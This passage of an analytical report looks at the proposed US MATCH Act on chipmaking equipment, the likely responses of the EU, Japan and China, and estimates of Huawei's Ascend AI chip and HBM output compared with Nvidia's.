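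*Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma said large EU countries and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, support the Dutch position. The EU could do more than protest. It has a statute that can forbid European companies to obey listed foreign laws, and an instrument against economic coercion that allows tariffs and other penalties. Either would force ASML to choose between breaking European law to comply with American law and losing access to American components.

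Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss makes the optics for every ASML lithography machine. IO+ reports that Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned that selective enforcement could erode European trust. Their complaint has some merit, because the United States still lets Nvidia sell some AI chips in China while it tries to stop ASML from repairing machines there.

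Japan has the same 150 days and perhaps as much to lose. Tokyo Electron made about 44 per cent of its sales in China in the year to March 2024, and Japan's current controls don't cover many of its machines. Under the act, the company could no longer supply or service SMIC's older fabs. Japan could adopt the restrictions itself and keep control of its licensing, but China would then blame it for a US policy.

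### Would the act help ASML's Chinese rivals?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. He estimates that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+.

Those figures look too high for servicing alone. On 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, a 14.5 per cent loss is about €4.7 billion, more than half of what ASML earned worldwide from service and upgrades. Dassen's estimate probably includes lost machine sales to China, either because the act would block them or because customers would not want machines that nobody could maintain.

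His argument is stronger for the long run than for the next few years. A fab that has lost ASML's support would be far more willing to test a Chinese machine, and customers' reluctance has been one of the main obstacles to Chinese lithography. But the state-owned maker Aishengna plans to build only about 20 immersion machines in 2027. On the assumptions in the previous section, they would do the work of fewer than six of ASML's, or about 2 per cent of the 300 machines China already has. If the loss of servicing cut the output of those existing machines by more than that in a year, the new Chinese machines would not make up for it.

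If Chinese makers reach 100 good machines a year, threatening to withdraw service would give the US much less leverage. The US therefore has a reason to use the threat early, but doing so would also help Chinese makers reach that output sooner.

### Beijing's answer

China has objected to each round of allied controls. In July 2026 it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported. It has tended to blame the United States more than the Netherlands. When the Dutch government restricted two more DUV models in September 2024, the Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries, according to the South China Morning Post.

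If ASML obeyed the MATCH Act, China could also punish the company directly. IO+ points to China's blocking rules, which let the government forbid companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A Chinese fab could then sue ASML for refusing to repair its machines.

China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. Within weeks, some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production lines. On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls, modelled on American ones, that would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. It planned to review applications case by case when the goods were for making chips at 14 nanometres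 or below, or for the machines that make them. ASML's machines move wafers with motors that contain rare-earth magnets, so the company could have needed Chinese approval for its supplies.

The United States partly backed down. Under the truce Trump and Xi reached a few weeks later, China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended its affiliates rule. China kept its April 2025 licensing system, so it could still slow deliveries.

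At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and European car factories began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. This suggests that China can put pressure on a European government by withholding even cheap, simple chips.

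Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, while Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The two-month extension of the American suspension, to 10 January 2027, suggests that the truce is still holding, but does not by itself show what China has done about its side of the agreement.

If Congress passes the defence bill on its usual schedule, Trump will probably have to decide on the MATCH Act shortly before the suspension runs out. China could treat his signature as a breach of the truce and bring back its October controls. But the act would not bind ASML or Tokyo Electron until at least the spring, so China could instead wait and use the 150 days to press the Dutch and Japanese governments not to comply.

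## China's output of AI chips under the controls

The United States restricted chipmaking equipment largely to limit China's supply of AI chips, so the number of AI chips China makes is the most direct test of the policy. Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the country's output by computing power, according to a 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend and does not publish how many it makes, so every production figure for them is an outside estimate or a leak.

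### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Most estimates for 2024 fall between 400,000 and a little over 500,000 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares the published figures and estimates that the 2024 total included about 400,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 50,000 of the newer 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. For 2025 it estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. Its 910C estimates rely mainly on SemiAnalysis, which explains its figures in far more detail than Bernstein or the newspapers.

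Those SemiAnalysis figures come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which adds up the dies and memory that Huawei could obtain, then allows for manufacturing losses. It was published in September 2025, so its total for that year was partly a forecast.

Several of the 2026 figures are Huawei's plans as insiders described them to reporters. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 million, based on how many chips each source of memory could support.

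| Year | Source | Ascend chips | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | Press report |
| 2024 | 36kr, a Chinese news site | 400,000 (910B only) | Press report |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Supplies of dies and memory |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Not explained |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | Brokerage estimate |
| 2025 | You and colleagues | 800,000 | Comparison of other estimates |
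| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Supplies of dies and memory |
| 2026 | Gulf News | 600,000 (910C only) | Huawei's plan, from unnamed people |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million | Huawei's reported expectation |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Supplies of memory |

The two figures of 1.5 million may both come from the same plans inside Huawei, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of Epoch AI's total is a plan to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. Two insiders described that plan in a report carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026).

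Huawei's expected revenue gives a rough check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, or an average of $8,000 per chip if it sells them all. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the best model, the 950DT. At that price, Huawei's 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. That seems low, so Huawei may be selling fewer than 1.5 million, perhaps because it is keeping some for its own data centres or finishing many too late to sell in 2026.

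For 2027, Epoch AI forecasts only what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It expects about 240,000 such chips in 2026. Its forecast uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the DRAM maker CXMT, whose HBM capacity would grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. If that growth is steady and a finished chip follows its memory wafer by five months, the chips of 2026 draw on about 7,500 wafers a month and those of 2027 on about 32,000. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's share of this memory to fall from 75 to 70 per cent, which gives for 2027:

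**240,000 × (32,000 / 7,500) × (70 / 75) ≈ 960,000 chips**

If Huawei made another 750,000 chips with ordinary memory, its total would be about 1.7 million, only slightly more than in 2026. This assumes that CXMT's yield doesn't improve and that each chip needs as much HBM as it does now. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. These should be faster, but if they also carry more memory, the same amount of HBM will be enough for fewer chips.

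### Why the estimates differ

Some reports count dies and others count finished chips. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would raise its 2026 output to as many as 1.6 million dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 600,000 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million of them. Treating the 1.6 million dies as chips could therefore overstate production by up to a factor of two.

Estimates also differ in how they treat imported parts. You et al. suggest that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covers only chips made entirely in China, which would leave out any with imported dies or memory. Patel et al. consider the figure far too low. The Commerce Department also had an interest in reporting a low number, because it would suggest that the controls were working.

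JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with around three months at TSMC for similar nodes. A wafer that SMIC starts in June therefore counts towards that year's wafer production but the next year's chip output.

Yield makes the biggest difference to forecasts of what SMIC could produce. At the yields of 20 and 40 per cent reported for Huawei's large AI dies, a wafer provides 16 or 32 good ones. Patel and colleagues assume that Ascends take up at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. Since each 910C needs two dies, that would be enough for:

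- 20 per cent yield: 20,000 × 12 × 16 / 2 ≈ 1.9 million 910Cs a year
- 40 per cent yield: 20,000 × 12 × 32 / 2 ≈ 3.8 million 910Cs a year

The ChinaTalk interview *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* includes the claim that SMIC could make millions of Huawei's Ascend chips even at a 20 per cent yield. The arithmetic roughly supports this, provided that Huawei has enough memory for all of them.

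### Computing power compared with Nvidia's

Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Epoch AI converts both companies' chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, that could do as many calculations per second. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Huawei's Ascend 950 can do about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older 910C cannot use that format directly. With 16-bit numbers, it can do about 780 trillion calculations a second, or 0.79 of the H100's 989 trillion.

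Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 then works out as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 by the same estimate, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore a quarter of Nvidia's in chips but much smaller in computing power:

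**880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent**

The share reaches only 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. If Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of Chinese output, China will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5 per cent of Nvidia's total. China's share of world output is even smaller, because Google, Amazon and AMD also make large numbers of AI chips.

Huawei's output of computing power grew from about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025, but it may have fallen relative to Nvidia's in 2026. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025. If each was worth two H100s on average, which is a guess, Huawei's output that year was about 6 per cent of Nvidia's. If each was worth two and a half, it was 4.7 per cent, still higher than the share for 2026.

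These figures describe peak speed, and real performance also depends on software. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Peak speed can also make Ascends look worse than they are, because a chip generating an AI model's answer spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300, although its peak calculating speed in the lowest-precision format is less than a sixth of the B300's.

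### What came from abroad

American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from it, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910B and 1.05 million Ascend 910C chips.

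That was more than Huawei needed for two years. On SemiAnalysis's figures, it shipped about 600,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs in 2024 and 2025. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, those chips used:

**(600,000 + 2 × 700,000) / 0.8 = 2.5 million dies**

SMIC made some of the dies in Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei could have relied on TSMC alone. Ascend sales up to 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can make with its machines. They are mainly evidence of a large loophole in the rules on chip manufacturing abroad.

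Huawei's memory also came from abroad. Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in the few weeks between the announcement of the American HBM rule in December 2024 and its compliance deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. A 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile could supply 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues blame the size of the stockpile on months of public warning, a problem that also let Chinese fabs buy lithography machines early.

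Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of this memory, or 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that Ascend chips made up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses. That leaves about 45 million, enough for about 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that HBM smuggled into China in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

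Huawei will probably have used up this stockpile of foreign HBM by the end of 2026. Without the chips that contain foreign HBM, its output for the year would be about 990,000 chips, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's output. This figure better measures what China can now make from its own supplies, although some of those chips may contain leftover TSMC dies.

### Processors or memory

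A shortage of HBM currently limits Huawei's output. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they thought many would sit unused until memory was available. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

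Huawei needs only a small part of that capacity for its 2026 production. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for the 910C's. A wafer holds roughly 140 of the smaller dies. At the defect density that gives the larger die a 40 per cent yield, about 57 per cent of them would work, enough for 40 chips per wafer instead of 16. The monthly requirement is then:

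- 1,070,000 Ascend 950s: 1,070,000 / 40 / 12 ≈ 2,200 wafers
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs: 430,000 / 16 / 12 ≈ 2,200 wafers

Together they need less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity, before packaging losses. SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which could double the number of defects, but even then the share would be about a sixth.

Other Chinese chip designers can still be short of 7-nanometre capacity at SMIC, because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors and gives its smaller customers what is left. A designer with little access to SMIC can run out of processors before memory, while Huawei runs out of memory first. But the figure for SMIC's capacity is an outside estimate, and if the true figure is much lower, processors and memory could run short at about the same time.

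Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of its dies. That would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. They expected the HBM shortage to reduce production to about 300,000.

That forecast was too low because Huawei changed its design. The 950PR appears to use memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. This memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's HBM, so Huawei sells the chip for the stage when an AI model reads its input, which depends more on calculation than on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had considered this kind of memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei has since planned half of its 2026 output around it, though the 950PR is less versatile than the 910C.

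The controls on lithography machines therefore limit the speed of each Ascend chip more than the number produced. SMIC's best process has about half the transistor density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation. The Ascend 950 also has less processor silicon than Nvidia's B300, about 800 square millimetres compared with 1,700, probably because larger dies would yield too poorly at SMIC. The rest of the performance gap with Nvidia comes from chip design, clock speed and power, which have less to do with SMIC's machines.

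The equipment controls explain only part of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Two other American controls stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips and South Korean companies from selling it HBM, so Huawei needs SMIC for the chips and CXMT for the HBM. The equipment controls make these Chinese substitutes worse or slower to arrive.

### CXMT's memory and the tools it needs

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10 per cent of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it is new to HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that earned most of the world's HBM revenue that quarter. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave more detail, citing two people familiar with the matter. CXMT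 had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

An HBM stack is difficult to make because one bad layer can ruin all the others. Suppose a stack has eight layers and each has the same chance of surviving. To get a 25 per cent yield, each layer has to succeed about 84 per cent of the time:

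- 0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25
- 0.956⁸ ≈ 0.70

In a simple model that ignores faults affecting the whole stack, CXMT would match SK Hynix's yield if it raised its success rate per layer from 84 to about 96 per cent. Modest improvements in each step could therefore nearly triple the supply without any new machines.

CXMT also has plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity that it could convert. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM will take up only 8.6 per cent of its DRAM wafers in 2026 and 20 per cent in 2028. To convert a line, CXMT needs tools that etch deep vertical holes through each die, fill them with metal, thin the wafers and stack the dies. Epoch AI lists which of these the export controls cover:

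| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Specific export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | On Lam's machines, but not on Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Cutting the dies apart | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Inspecting the result | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

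American suppliers also face an end-use control on advanced DRAM fabs, and Japan's rules have no equivalent. Patel and colleagues note that the latest bonding machines, which press the dies together, are restricted too, but that CXMT can use older machines, which are slower but add little cost. They consider the tools for the vertical holes much more important, and report that CXMT could still get leading tools of this kind from Japan in September 2025. CXMT was not on the Entity List then and had stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. Packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were also preparing to do some of the stacking, so a control that named only CXMT would miss part of the supply chain.

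The MATCH Act's restriction on tools for the vertical holes could affect Ascend production sooner than the Act's other provisions, because it applies to the component Huawei is shortest of. CXMT's existing stock of tools would delay the effect.

Prices suggest that the shortage is real. HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels in China, and Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent. Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

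### A small share or a temporary lag?

Huawei's chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is plausible. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. But American restrictions and Chinese policy both keep Nvidia out of that market, so Huawei can lead it without making many chips by world standards.

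Imports could also change China's supply of computing power faster than any new fab. In December 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China, but Chinese companies couldn't order it until several months later, and then only for certain uses. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 880,000 of them would match the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026. A decision to buy or sell that many could outweigh a year of progress at SMIC and CXMT.

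The case that China's lag is temporary depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times in 2028. By then Huawei could make almost a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, up from about 120,000 in 2026.

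Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow too, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei does with Chinese HBM, down from nearly 200 times in 2026. If that lead kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up about 13 years after 2028. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei's output would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. Chips with ordinary memory or smuggled HBM would add to Huawei's totals. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

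As memory becomes easier for China to get, its slower processors will matter more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get 9 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2028, up from 2.7 times in 2026. The restrictions on lithography would then hold Huawei back more than they do now, because SMIC would still be making 5- to 7-nanometre-class chips while TSMC moved to finer ones.

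Epoch AI also considered a much more optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at least 12 times as many as Chinese HBM would allow in 2028, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The estimates up to 2028 clearly favour the view that China's share will be small. In the 2030 scenario, its output could still become very large in absolute terms, since 12 million H100-equivalents is about half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.
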